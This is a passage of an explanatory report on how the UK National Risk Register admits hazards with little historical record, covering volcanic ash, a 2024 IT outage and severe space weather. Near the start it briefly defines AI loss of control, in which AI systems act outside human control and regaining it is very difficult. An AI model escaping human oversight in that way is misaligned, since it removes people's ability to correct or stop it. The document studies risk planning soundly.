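# How hazards with little or no historical record enter national risk registers, and what this suggests for AI loss of control

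## What a national risk register is and how an entry is made

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious emergencies it plans for. Each entry describes one emergency, such as a flood, a pandemic or the collapse of the electricity grid, with an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The United Kingdom has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008, and several other governments keep similar assessments.

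Some hazards in a national risk register, such as floods and rail accidents, happen often enough for officials to count them. Others have little or no historical record. The UK, for example, plans for a solar storm stronger than any that has hit a modern power grid, and for a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. How such hazards enter the register matters for a newer candidate, AI loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. As of July 2026, it has no entry of its own among the emergencies in the UK register.

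### Who uses the register, and for what

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July 2026. It is written for people who prepare for emergencies as part of their work in businesses, voluntary organisations and public bodies. Households get their advice from a separate website. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says, for instance, that a company reading the pandemic entry should check whether its plans would still work during long staff absences and supply chain failures.

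Much of the register's use is local. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, and each writes a community risk register for its own area. These local registers use the national scales. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example, has the same five likelihood bands as the national register. Central government uses the register's scenarios to assess preparedness. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) records that officials reviewed 23 response capabilities in 2026 against planning assumptions built on those scenarios. Only hazards listed in the register go through these checks under their own names.

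The stated aim of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is to cover a representative range of risks, not every risk, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. This is sensible, since no list could cover everything. But it also gives officials a reason to leave a new hazard off the list if its consequences resemble those of a hazard already on it, because existing plans may be enough. Whether they are enough depends on how close the resemblance is, which is uncertain for a hazard nobody has seen.

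### The classified assessment behind the register

The NRR is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes the NSRA's history. Until 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office unit responsible for emergency planning, produced two assessments. The National Risk Assessment (NRA) covered domestic emergencies over five years, and national and local planners based their contingency plans on it. The NSRA of that time covered broader security risks, including risks abroad, over 20 years. Infectious diseases generally went into the NRA. In 2019 the Secretariat merged the two assessments under the name NSRA.

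The UK government published the first NRR in 2008 and further editions in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2020, then in August 2023, on 16 January 2025 and on 14 July 2026. Some editions have matched the secret document more closely than others. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to use the same structure and method as the NSRA, and it disclosed more than any earlier edition.

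Until recently, officials redid the whole assessment every few years. They now update individual risks on a rolling basis. The January 2025 edition, the first to draw on that process, contained 89 risks. The 2026 edition has 95, of which 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios.

### The steps of an entry

Officials formally identify risks by consulting experts in departments, the devolved governments, the scientific community, universities and industry. In practice, real incidents often prompt changes to the register, including several in 2026. A new entry on "digital resilience failure" draws on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, and reported cyber attacks on the water sector led to another new entry. Officials also revised the entry on a national power outage because of the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal. When a hazard has never occurred, somebody has to use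 other evidence to argue for including it.

A hazard like flooding can take thousands of forms, so officials next choose one or a few scenarios to assess. They use the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 register, the scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The register includes more than one scenario when versions of a hazard would need different planning, so coastal, river and surface-water flooding each have their own.

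The scenario is meant for planning, but readers have long tended to mistake it for a forecast. Dame Deirdre Hine raised this concern in a 2010 review of the response to swine flu. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the method, including the use of several scenarios for one risk, and plans to apply the results from 2027.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that, before the pandemic, a scenario had to be informative and representative of the consequences and had to pass a threshold of likelihood, among other conditions. These two matter a good deal for hazards without a record. The second makes the procedure slightly circular, because officials need some idea of how likely a scenario is before they can admit it to the process that estimates its likelihood.

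**Likelihood.** The responsible department estimates the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. For non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and the department works from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, the period is two years, because those threats change faster. There the assessors weigh the intent and capability of attackers together with the vulnerability of their targets. Either way the result falls into one of five bands. For a hazard whose yearly chance stays constant, the bands correspond to these average intervals:

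| Score | Chance within the period | Non-malicious (five years): about once in | Malicious (two years): about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | more than 2,500 years | more than 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 500–2,500 years | 200–1,000 years |
| 3 | 1–5% | 100–500 years | 40–200 years |
| 4 | 5–25% | 18–100 years | 7–40 years |
| 5 | over 25% | less than 18 years | less than 7 years |

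Each boundary is five times the one below it, so an estimate must be off by more than a factor of five to land more than one column away. Because the periods differ, an attack and an accident in the same column have different yearly chances. At the column boundaries, the attack's yearly chance is about two and a half times the accident's.

For malicious risks, assessors use the probability yardstick of UK intelligence analysts, a standard set of phrases with a percentage range for each. Its lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5%, which includes the register's three lowest bands, so the same phrase describes a one-in-30 risk and a one-in-1,000 risk.

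A briefing that Matt Hancock received on becoming health secretary in 2018 shows how officials estimate likelihood when they can count past events. They put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Over five years that comes to about 14%, which is band 4 on the present scale. But this estimate covers influenza pandemics of any severity, while the scale is meant for the chance of the reasonable worst case, which officials put at 750,000 deaths in the same briefing.

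**Impact.** Assessors score the harm from the scenario over seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour (including public outrage), security, international order and the environment. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and these combine into one overall score from 1 to 5, with the most severe consequences driving the result. The UK government printed some of the thresholds in the 2025 register:

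| Score | Label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The top band has no upper limit, so the pandemic scenario in the 2019 NSRA, which assumed 820,000 deaths, would score the same on this measure as an accident that killed 1,100 people. For hazards whose worst versions are very large, the score therefore does not distinguish between outcomes in the range where they differ most.

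Impact scores can also change greatly when the hazard has not. In the 2025 matrix, the loss of drinking water through infrastructure failure was in the bottom row for impact. In the 2026 matrix, it is in the top row. The UK government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than assessors had expected. Water supply is a familiar system with plenty of data. If reassessment can change its score this much, first scores for unfamiliar hazards deserve a good deal of caution.

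Assessors record their uncertainty by giving each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that might change the result. On each risk's own page, the 2023 and 2025 editions show this rating as lines extending from the dot that marks the risk's position. The summary matrix, which most people look at, omits these lines and shows only the box each risk falls in.

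**Expert challenge.** Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and government then review the work. Each panel has an independent chair. Expert review has grown since the pandemic. The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first external review of the NSRA in 2021. By mid-2025 the government had set up five standing advisory groups and was preparing three more, according to its update on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations (UK government, 2025).

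In 2023, the UK government listed the experts' tasks as refining the information, pointing out uncertainty, resolving inconsistencies in the scoring of impact, improving how assessors communicate impact, and identifying long-term trends. The list does not name likelihood, though the experts may well discuss it as part of uncertainty. When a hazard has no historical record, likelihood is the number outsiders most need to challenge.

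**Ownership.** Every risk has a lead government department, which is responsible for assessing and preparing for it. This arrangement is older than the register. According to UK government guidance, the Home Secretary announced the lead departments for different kinds of emergency in July 2002. The Cabinet Office designates the lead department, usually choosing the one that already handles policy in the area. The lead department scores the risk, so it has to be chosen early, but most of its work comes later, in prevention, planning, exercises, response and recovery.

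The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) shows how public bodies divide responsibility for unusual hazards. For volcanic eruptions that disrupt air traffic, the Met Office, the national weather service, identifies the risk, and the Department for Transport assesses it and prepares for it. For severe space weather, the Met Office both identifies and assesses the risk, and three departments divide the preparation according to whether the storm affects satellites, aircraft or the electricity network.

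Departments must also scan for new risks, but only within their assigned areas, so a hazard with no clear owner starts at a disadvantage. If an emergency occurs and no owner is obvious, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which department should lead, and coordinates the response in the meantime. Since the Covid-19 Inquiry, it has also co-led on risks that would affect the whole system of government, such as pandemics and national power outages, though the lead department keeps its role.

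**Publication.** A published entry normally contains the scenario, its place on the matrix and the capabilities a response would need. The government withholds some material to protect national security or commercial confidentiality. It merges some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plots only the average of their scores, and it leaves out a few areas. A hazard's absence from the NRR therefore does not quite prove that it is absent from the NSRA.

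### Acute and chronic risks

Everything described so far applies to acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Risks are classified by the kind of response they need, regardless of severity. Antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them, counts as chronic although it already kills thousands of people a year in the UK.

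Earlier editions included both acute and chronic risks. The UK government removed chronic risks from the NSRA in 2022 and from the NRR in 2023, reasoning that emergency planners needed a list of emergencies. Climate change, antimicrobial resistance and serious organised crime lost their entries, though the 2023 edition still described them briefly in its chapter on method. In 2025 the government gave a second reason, that estimates based on probability and impact work less well for systemic and enduring risks.

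The January 2025 register listed the chronic risks by name while the analysis behind them was still classified. On 8 July 2025 the UK government published *Chronic risks analysis*, its first separate assessment of these risks. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, including the effects of AI. Assessors study them using methods from futures studies and systems thinking, and do not plot them on the register's matrix.

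Chronic risks can make acute risks more likely or more serious. For example, a pandemic would be more serious in a population whose antibiotics no longer work. The owners of acute risks must now show, at every update, how chronic risks affect theirs. But a hazard that is only on the chronic list has no scored worst case for emergency planners to test their capabilities against.

### What "unprecedented" covers

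People call a hazard unprecedented for different reasons. One is that the event has never happened. For example, the 2026 pandemic entry includes "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease caused by a pathogen not yet known, and another entry covers a nuclear miscalculation between other states.

Other events have happened, but only before the technology existed that would now make them dangerous. Icelandic volcanoes spread ash over Europe for centuries before there were aircraft to fly through it. When the great solar storm of 1859 hit, the telegraph was the only large electrical network.

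Other hazards are trends that have not yet peaked. Antimicrobial resistance is well documented. In 2023 the UK government put its annual toll at 7,600 deaths in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. But it may reach a level that has no precedent.

A hazard with little or no historical record can still be foreseeable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the description of the pandemic by a number of witnesses and departments as a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have contemplated it. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks, which made a coronavirus outbreak at pandemic scale foreseeable. Two of the Inquiry's expert witnesses, David Alexander and Bruce Mann, went further and held that most civil emergencies are foreseeable in some form. A missing record makes a hazard hard to quantify, but planners can still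 know quite well what to worry about.

Placing a hazard on the grid of likelihood and impact requires a number, and Disease X, solar storms and rising drug resistance each lack a different part of the information needed to produce it. Disease X has no past frequency from which to estimate a likelihood. Solar storms have some record of frequency, but their impact depends on how satellites and power grids would behave under a strain they have never experienced. Drug resistance has been measured extensively, but it is not a single event whose chance over five years could be estimated.

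The bands spare a department from giving an exact likelihood, but it must still choose one band when the estimate spans several. For example, an expert might reasonably put the chance of a new hazard over five years anywhere between 0.5% and 10%, which covers three of the five bands. Having to choose one in such cases is part of why the Royal Academy of Engineering advised in 2021 that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities.

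## Noticing a missing hazard: volcanic ash and the review of 2010

A department can only score a hazard that somebody has proposed, and officials do not always notice when one is missing. Specialists had known for decades that volcanic ash endangers aircraft. Yet the NRA, the assessment then used for domestic emergencies, had no entry for ash when an Icelandic eruption shut British airspace in April 2010.

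### The closure of April 2010

Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in southern Iceland, began erupting on 20 March 2010 for the first time in 190 years, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Volcanic Ash* (2010). For three weeks the eruption mostly affected Iceland. Then it turned explosive, wind carried the ash towards Europe, and authorities closed the airspace of the UK and many of its neighbours for about a week. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which investigated the episode, put the cost to the UK economy at hundreds of millions of pounds.

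The closure lasted as long as it did because nobody had agreed how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through. The guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, was to avoid ash altogether. Sir John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2010, explained in the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) that engine damage depends on the concentration of ash and on how long the aircraft stays in it. But jet engines cost millions of pounds, so manufacturers were reluctant to test them with ash. Engineers and regulators therefore had to agree on a tolerable concentration while aircraft were grounded.

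The danger was known before 2010. The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) gives the example of a British Airways flight that narrowly escaped disaster in 1982, after Mount Galunggung erupted in Indonesia. Some earth scientists said they had warned the government about Icelandic eruptions for years and felt that it took little notice. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, told the MPs that the event "wasn't particularly a surprise to the volcanology community", but that the message had not got through.

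Some people inside government also knew that volcanic ash endangers aircraft. Andrew Miller, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons committee, had once flown near the erupting volcano on Montserrat with the Royal Navy. The helicopter pilot refused to go closer for photographs, because a little dust in the engines can bring a helicopter down. Miller told this story in a Commons debate in September 2011, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011), when he asked how the Cabinet Office collects what other departments already know. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, conceded that it did not always succeed in doing so.

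### How aviation disruption left the assessment

The committee's central finding, published in March 2011, was that in 2009, a year before the eruption, officials dropped the risk of a natural disaster disrupting aviation, despite warnings from earth scientists (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011).

Nobody has publicly established why volcanic ash was missing from the register. The committee wrote that "no explanation was provided" and suspected that communication between earth scientists and government had broken down (Smulian, 2011, *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*). Six months later Miller told the Commons that he still could not find anyone who admitted responsibility.

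Beddington remembered this differently. He told the Lords committee in 2020 that when he started as chief scientific adviser "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanos in Iceland", which he called "a very large error" because one erupts about every four years. It would be odd for officials to remove a risk nobody had thought about, but the two accounts fit together if the item removed in 2009 covered natural hazards and aviation in general, with no analysis of volcanic ash behind it. The committee's wording supports that reading, although press coverage and some MPs described the deletion as one of volcanic ash itself. If so, the UK removed a broad heading under which somebody might have considered ash, without ever having assessed ash itself.

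Miller was certain that earth scientists would have been "knocking at the Minister's door" if they had seen the deletion. But the NRA was classified, so they had no direct way of finding out about it.

It is less clear how much a listing would have helped. The committee thought the government would "undoubtedly" have coped better. But the main obstacles were an international rule and a lack of engine data, and listing ash in a British planning document would not have changed either by itself. SASIG (2010), a group that follows aviation policy, reported that when MPs asked Lord Adonis, transport secretary during the crisis, why Britain was so unprepared, he referred them to the Civil Aviation Authority. However, the authority had more specific guidance and protocols ready when another Icelandic volcano disrupted flights in May 2011. If it could produce these within a year after the crisis,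 a department with a reason to ask for them could probably have had them before the crisis.

### The chief scientific adviser's part, and the government's reply

The MPs were surprised to learn that Beddington had not been directly involved in the NRA and had no formal role in approving its contents. He had also had little to do with the horizon scanning that fed it, the routine search for threats that have not yet materialised. The committee's often-quoted phrase that he had "little or no input" referred only to severe weather, and it was an inference. In December 2010, after a spell of harsh winter weather, the transport secretary announced that Beddington would look into future planning assumptions, which suggested that he had not done so before. But Beddington himself told the Lords that the chief scientific adviser's role in the risk assessment was "really very minor" when he arrived,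 and that he "started to make fusses" as emergencies occurred.

To fix this, the committee proposed that the Cabinet Office should not sign off the NRA until the chief scientific adviser was satisfied with the science in it. It also proposed that an independent scientific committee should review the whole document, because neither Parliament nor the public could read it.

The government replied in May 2011, and Maude updated its answer in the September debate. He had sent the draft 2011 assessment to Beddington for comment, and an independent scientific advice group would be in place for the 2012 assessment. The committee thus got most of its second proposal and only part of its first, because Beddington was consulted but did not have to be satisfied with the assessment. The role grew under his successor, Sir Mark Walport, who attended a presentation of the assessment to the Cabinet in 2013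 and signed the foreword to the 2016 edition with the responsible minister.

### The search for other gaps

The committee's four case studies were swine flu and the ash cloud, which had just happened, and cyber attacks and space weather, which had never caused a British emergency. According to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*, the MPs found that solar storms were missing from the assessment too.

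Volcanic ash had no entry in the national risk assessment before 2010, despite good evidence that it could harm aircraft, a long record of eruptions upwind of the UK, and specialists who expected more eruptions. This raised the question of which other natural hazards had equally good evidence but no entry. The first one identified was severe space weather. Beddington had begun work on it at about the time the inquiry started, and officials told the MPs to expect it in the 2011 assessment.

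Deciding which hazards are credible is harder than it looks in hindsight. Miller said that his committee received all sorts of letters proposing events that did not "quite add up to the laws of physics", and guessed that departments did too. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member of the committee, argued that officials should dismiss a risk only on scientific grounds, and never because it would be too expensive to deal with or too complex to plan for. That is a good rule for deciding which hazards to examine, but it is less useful for deciding which ones to list. Walport later gave the example of a very large asteroid, which is physically credible but unlikely to be tackled by any single nation.

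Beddington also commissioned a Blackett review, an expert study for government, of high-impact, low-probability events. It brought in outside specialists and made 11 recommendations. By his account, it also implied that the government should list such events. Officials began a list "in an ad hoc way" during his tenure. By 2020, a decade after the ash cloud, the register had new entries, but he knew of no complete survey and said that something more comprehensive would be very welcome.

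### Two entries for volcanoes

The 2012 edition of the NRR, which drew on the 2011 assessment, was the first to include volcanic hazards. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) lists two styles of eruption, "explosive ash rich" and "effusive gas rich", together with severe space weather.

The ash-rich scenario is a larger version of what happened in April 2010, with about twice as much severe disruption to flights. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, in the current online register, describes a three-month eruption that severely disrupts flights on up to 15 days, not necessarily in a row, and moderately disrupts them on another ten.

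Officials had some basis for estimating how often ash would arrive. The UK government's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions* cites research that puts the chance of an ash plume over northern Europe at 20% in any ten years. If the chance is constant, that means one plume about every 45 years, or about an 11% chance over the register's five-year period. The 11% covers any plume, so a three-month eruption with 15 days of severe disruption must be less likely. If Iceland has one eruption every four years, as Beddington's figure suggests, only about one in eleven sends ash that far. This may help to explain the oversight, because even though eruptions were frequent, a count of British emergencies would have included none caused by ash.

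In the gas-rich scenario, an effusive eruption pours out lava for months and releases large amounts of sulphurous gas. The scenario is based on the Laki eruption in Iceland in 1783–84, which spread a haze over much of Europe. The evidence is therefore mostly historical, such as descriptions of the haze and burial registers that show unusually many deaths. Maude told MPs that such an eruption could produce toxic levels of gas at ground level and at the height where aircraft fly. He described it as less likely than an ash-rich eruption but with very significant impacts. A later Department for Transport answer in Parallel Parliament shows that the 2017 register still covered both kinds of eruption, with the gas-rich one as a source of air pollution.

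The gas-rich entry is the more useful of the two for understanding how hazards without a modern record enter a register. The 2010 eruption was not a precedent for it. The evidence had been available for more than two centuries, but officials only started talking to volcanologists in 2010. By September of that year SAGE, the scientific group that advises government during emergencies, was working with Icelandic colleagues on scenarios for larger eruptions. Because the experts were asked about Icelandic volcanoes in general, and not only about a repeat of April, the government planned for something worse than it had just experienced. Without the ash cloud, Laki probably would not have come to a minister's attention in 2011.

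### The IT outage of July 2024

The entry on "digital resilience failure" in the 2026 register is a recent case of the same kind. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers running Microsoft Windows around the world. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, has pointed out that machines running Linux, another operating system, kept working. The entry appeared two years after the crash, and volcanic ash took about as long to be added after the ash cloud.

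The scenario goes well beyond the event that prompted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists the main effects as a shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, with widespread failure of smartphones and other smart devices. The assessors put the likelihood between 1% and over 25% and the impact between moderate and catastrophic, each range covering three of the five bands. They had a recent, well-studied incident to draw on but were still very unsure, because they were scoring a much larger failure that has not happened.

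An outage is also only the visible part of a wider problem, the UK's dependence on a few technology suppliers. In April 2026, three months before the new register, four MPs asked a minister and two committee chairs to have risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty" added to it. One of the four, Berry, announced the request in *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (2026). When Microsoft's services failed in November, Dame Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Science and Technology Committee, blamed the country's dependence on a small number of American suppliers in *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (UK Parliament, 2026). Outages fit easily among the acute risks because they have a date and a duration, but this dependence has neither, and a single failure does not readily lead to its being added to the register.

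### What a triggering event supplies

A triggering event is a real incident that leads officials to add or rewrite an entry. It leaves less need for someone to advocate for including a new hazard, because it provides a scenario with real durations and costs that assessors can scale up, and it ends arguments about whether the hazard is plausible. By 2010, officials could no longer dismiss a week without flights as science fiction, as they could have a year earlier.

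It also helps to settle who is responsible for a hazard. Before 2010, volcanologists studied eruptions and aviation regulators set the rules for aircraft, but neither group was clearly responsible for ash. The crisis forced them to work together, and the Civil Aviation Authority took on the job of writing the protocols. Assigning a risk to one department can create a different gap, however. Beddington worried that once a department such as transport was given a risk, others with relevant knowledge would stop contributing, and he used his weekly meetings with departmental scientific advisers to bring them back in.

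Of these benefits, attention is the most likely to fade. Parliament held an inquiry and a debate on the ash cloud, and one official told Miller that when the second volcano erupted, staff consulted the committee's report on how to handle it. Members of Parliament still consult the register during a crisis. In June 2026 the Labour MP Polly Billington asked a minister where the energy crisis over the Strait of Hormuz sat on the register, and the minister promised to come back to her on the specifics (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

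Even a very large event may produce no entry if it falls outside the register's scope. The Fukushima nuclear accident began nine days after the committee published its report, and SAGE had to advise whether to evacuate British citizens from Japan. Beddington said the risk was not in the register "for obvious reasons", because it was overseas.

### Where triggering events mislead

Walport told the Lords that governments are generally much better at managing the last emergency than the next one. When he became chief scientific adviser in 2013, the country was preoccupied with floods, and he found it difficult to persuade people to invest in protection against drought as well. He also said that the governments that did well against Covid-19 were generally those that had already experienced something similar. Experience prepares governments for similar events but can leave them poorly prepared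 for different ones. The UK, for example, faced Covid-19 with a pandemic scenario that officials had based on influenza.

The register's format has sometimes encouraged this. Every risk summary in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) includes details of previous incidents, which helps readers but is awkward for a hazard that has none. Recent events also enter the text quickly. An outbreak of hantavirus on the ship MV Hondius in May 2026 led to the evacuation of more than 20 British nationals, and by July the government was using hantavirus as an example of an emerging infectious disease.

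The events that prompt planning also tend to happen one at a time, and the plans reflect this. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises current plans for treating emergencies, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, separately when several might happen together or one might cause another.

The more serious weakness of listing hazards only after an incident is that the list will be least reliable where the first incident would do the most harm. The ash cloud was expensive, but it was a fairly mild warning about Icelandic volcanoes. The Geological Society noted at the time that others in Iceland could cause similar trouble on a considerably greater scale. Some hazards give no such warning. Beddington and Walport mentioned the asteroid and the collapse of a volcanic island in the Canaries, which could send a tsunami across the Atlantic. If officials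 wait for an incident before listing hazards like these, that incident will be the disaster itself.

### What horizon scanning has caught

Horizon scanning is supposed to cover that gap, but its record is mixed. It successfully identified space weather and cyber attacks as risks. The government's 2010 defence review rated cyber attacks a high risk and gave them a significant budget, although by 2011 the UK had not suffered one on the scale of an emergency. However, both hazards had already done damage abroad. The Stuxnet worm, for example, had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment programme, which gave officials a real case to reason from. Volcanic ash had also nearly caused a disaster abroad, in 1982, but scanning still missed it. This suggests that a foreign precedent helps only if people who know about it can reach whoever compiles the list of risks.

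The 2026 register suggests that officials can add risks without waiting for an accident. Two of the new risks are accidental damage to the national gas transmission network and significant disruption to the criminal justice system. The UK government cited general pressure on essential services as the reason for adding them and named no particular incident. But these are familiar systems, and their operators can describe how they might fail.

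The COBR Directorate, the Cabinet Office unit that runs crisis response, now monitors risks continuously. The Cabinet Office's near-term outlook of July 2026 covers heatwaves, wildfires, drought, animal diseases, Atlantic hurricanes, the El Niño climate pattern and energy prices, all of which have long records. An outlook for the coming months will naturally favour familiar hazards, so this does not prove that officials overlook unfamiliar ones. But such monitoring covers risks they already recognise, and the difficulty in 2009 was that they had not recognised volcanic ash.

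## Building a scenario from a thin record: severe space weather

Once officials accept that a hazard belongs in the assessment, they need a scenario that a department can score. For volcanic ash, they could start from the airspace closure of April 2010. Severe space weather had caused nothing comparable in Britain, so scientists built its scenarios from physics, old magnetic records and a few incidents abroad. They published the results in 2012 and have revised them four times since, so outsiders can follow how the numbers were chosen and why some changed.

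### What scientists knew in 2010

Space weather means disturbances in the upper atmosphere and near-Earth space that can disrupt technology. Most begin with eruptions on the Sun. In a coronal mass ejection, the Sun throws out a huge cloud of electrically charged gas. If the cloud hits the Earth, it can set off a geomagnetic storm, in which the Earth's magnetic field fluctuates. Eruptions can also cause a radiation storm, a burst of fast particles that damages satellites and, in severe cases, raises radiation levels in aircraft.

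Three months after the ash cloud, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Space Weather* (2010) summarised the evidence for MPs. The largest geomagnetic storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, disrupted telegraph systems around the world for up to eight hours. A weaker storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for nine hours and affected several million people. The storms of October and November 2003 cut off power in part of Sweden for an hour, permanently damaged a Japanese satellite worth $640 million and forced some aircraft to change route. A workshop report published by the US National Academies in 2008 cited an estimate that a repeat of the 1859 storm could cause $1–2 trillion of damage.

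According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Inquiry into scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2010), the 1989 storm also damaged British power equipment, and the grid's protection was strengthened afterwards. The society told MPs that the storms of 1859 and May 1921 would have been much more dangerous to a modern grid than those of 1989 and 2003.

### A long record of storms and a short record of damage

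British observatories have recorded the Earth's magnetic field since the 1850s, and tree rings and ice cores preserve traces of radiation storms from thousands of years ago. This is a lot of evidence for a rare hazard, but it is about the Sun and the Earth's magnetic field, and the harm depends on what people have built. *Space weather* (Hapgood and Thomson, 2010), a briefing for the insurance market Lloyd's, describes space weather as a natural hazard to which civilisation has become vulnerable by using advanced technologies.

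We can therefore learn little from the storms of 1859 and 1921 about how a storm would affect satellites or computer chips, and Quebec's grid in 1989 is only a rough guide to Britain's today. Andrew Miller, who chaired the Commons inquiry, said in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011) that "we do not really know" what another Carrington event would do to the grid, satellites or aircraft electronics.

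Even when a storm causes trouble, people may not notice the connection. Railways detect trains by passing a current through the track, and a geomagnetic storm can disrupt these circuits without damaging them. The signals work normally again once the storm has passed, which makes it hard to show that the storm caused the fault. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) mentions disruption in South Wales in 2003 as one likely case.

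Mobile phones are another example. The Sun sometimes emits bursts of radio noise, and calculations suggest that between 1960 and 1999 more than one a week was strong enough to interfere noticeably with a phone mast facing the rising or setting Sun. Yet Hapgood, Angling and colleagues knew of only one published report of a burst affecting a mobile network when they wrote *Development of space weather reasonable worst-case scenarios for the UK national risk* (2021). They suggested that commercial sensitivity might explain why nobody reported trouble with phones during the largest burst on record, in December 2006. The scarcity of reports could mean that the networks are robust, or that operators failed to recognise or report the problem.

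### The expert group and its method

The scenarios come from the Space Environment Impacts Expert Group, an independent group formed in autumn 2010 to support the national risk assessment. Its members in 2016 included university physicists and staff from the Met Office, the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK Space Agency and National Grid, which ran the electricity transmission network. Government officials had asked for the scenarios and wanted short documents they could take to the companies and public bodies running vulnerable systems. The experts agreed a format with the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

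For this reason the experts wrote a separate scenario for each kind of infrastructure or technology at risk, rather than a single story about a solar storm. For each one they identified the physical quantity that causes the damage. For the power grid, it is how fast the magnetic field changes. For satellite navigation, it is the number of electrons the signal passes through on its way down, because electrons delay the signal. The January 2026 edition has 19 scenarios, including one on public behaviour.

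The scenarios list the likely effects on each system but leave its operators to work out how to protect it. This is a sensible division of work. Grid engineers have no particular reason to know about the Sun, so space physicists estimate how violently the magnetic field might change. The engineers then decide how to protect their transformers, since the physicists don't know the condition of each one.

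For each quantity, the experts give a reasonable worst-case value, with its likely duration and geographical extent. This is usually the level expected about once a century, a benchmark that Hapgood and colleagues say governments widely use. They also consider rarer events where the consequences could be catastrophic. The nuclear industry, for example, has to consider events expected only once in 10,000 years.

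For the benchmark, the space weather experts departed from the usual order of work by fixing the frequency first and then estimating how large a once-a-century event would be. This largely avoids the circularity of the register's likelihood threshold, but it requires enough measurements to relate the size of an event to its frequency. Such measurements exist for at least some effects of solar storms, but not for many hazards without a record of harm.

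The experts give priority to peer-reviewed sources, cite their sources for each value, and comment on the quality of the evidence and how to improve it. They also mark missing values. In the 2026 edition, the scenario for distorted high-frequency radio signals still lists the duration and affected area as "TBD". Officials who use the documents can therefore see which numbers are firm.

The method is less uniform than the benchmark would lead a reader to expect. Some values come from a statistical analysis of past measurements, while others are scaled up from the worst event on record. The reasonable worst-case radio burst, for instance, is twice as strong as the one in December 2006. Doubling is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that a burst of that size happens once a century, and Hapgood and colleagues recommend replacing the doubling with a proper statistical analysis.

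### Working through the power grid scenario

During a geomagnetic storm, rapidly changing electric currents high above the Earth cause rapid changes in the magnetic field at ground level. These changes produce an electric field in the ground, which drives extra current into the grid through its transformers' earth connections. This current can make the grid's voltage unstable, trip its safety systems and burn the insulation inside transformers.

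The experts measure the hazard by how fast the magnetic field changes, in nanotesla per minute. Their reasonable worst case is a change of 5,000 nanotesla in one minute, which is a tenth of the UK's background field of about 50,000 nanotesla. The spike would last one to five minutes and could cover much of the country, and smaller spikes would follow over hours or days. The risk to the British grid starts to rise at about 500 nanotesla per minute.

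The fastest change measured in Britain is 1,100, at Eskdalemuir in Scotland during the storm of March 1989. Instruments in southern Sweden recorded about 2,700 in July 1982. The experts therefore had to extrapolate to reach 5,000, which is more than four times the British record, and they had two lines of evidence to support it.

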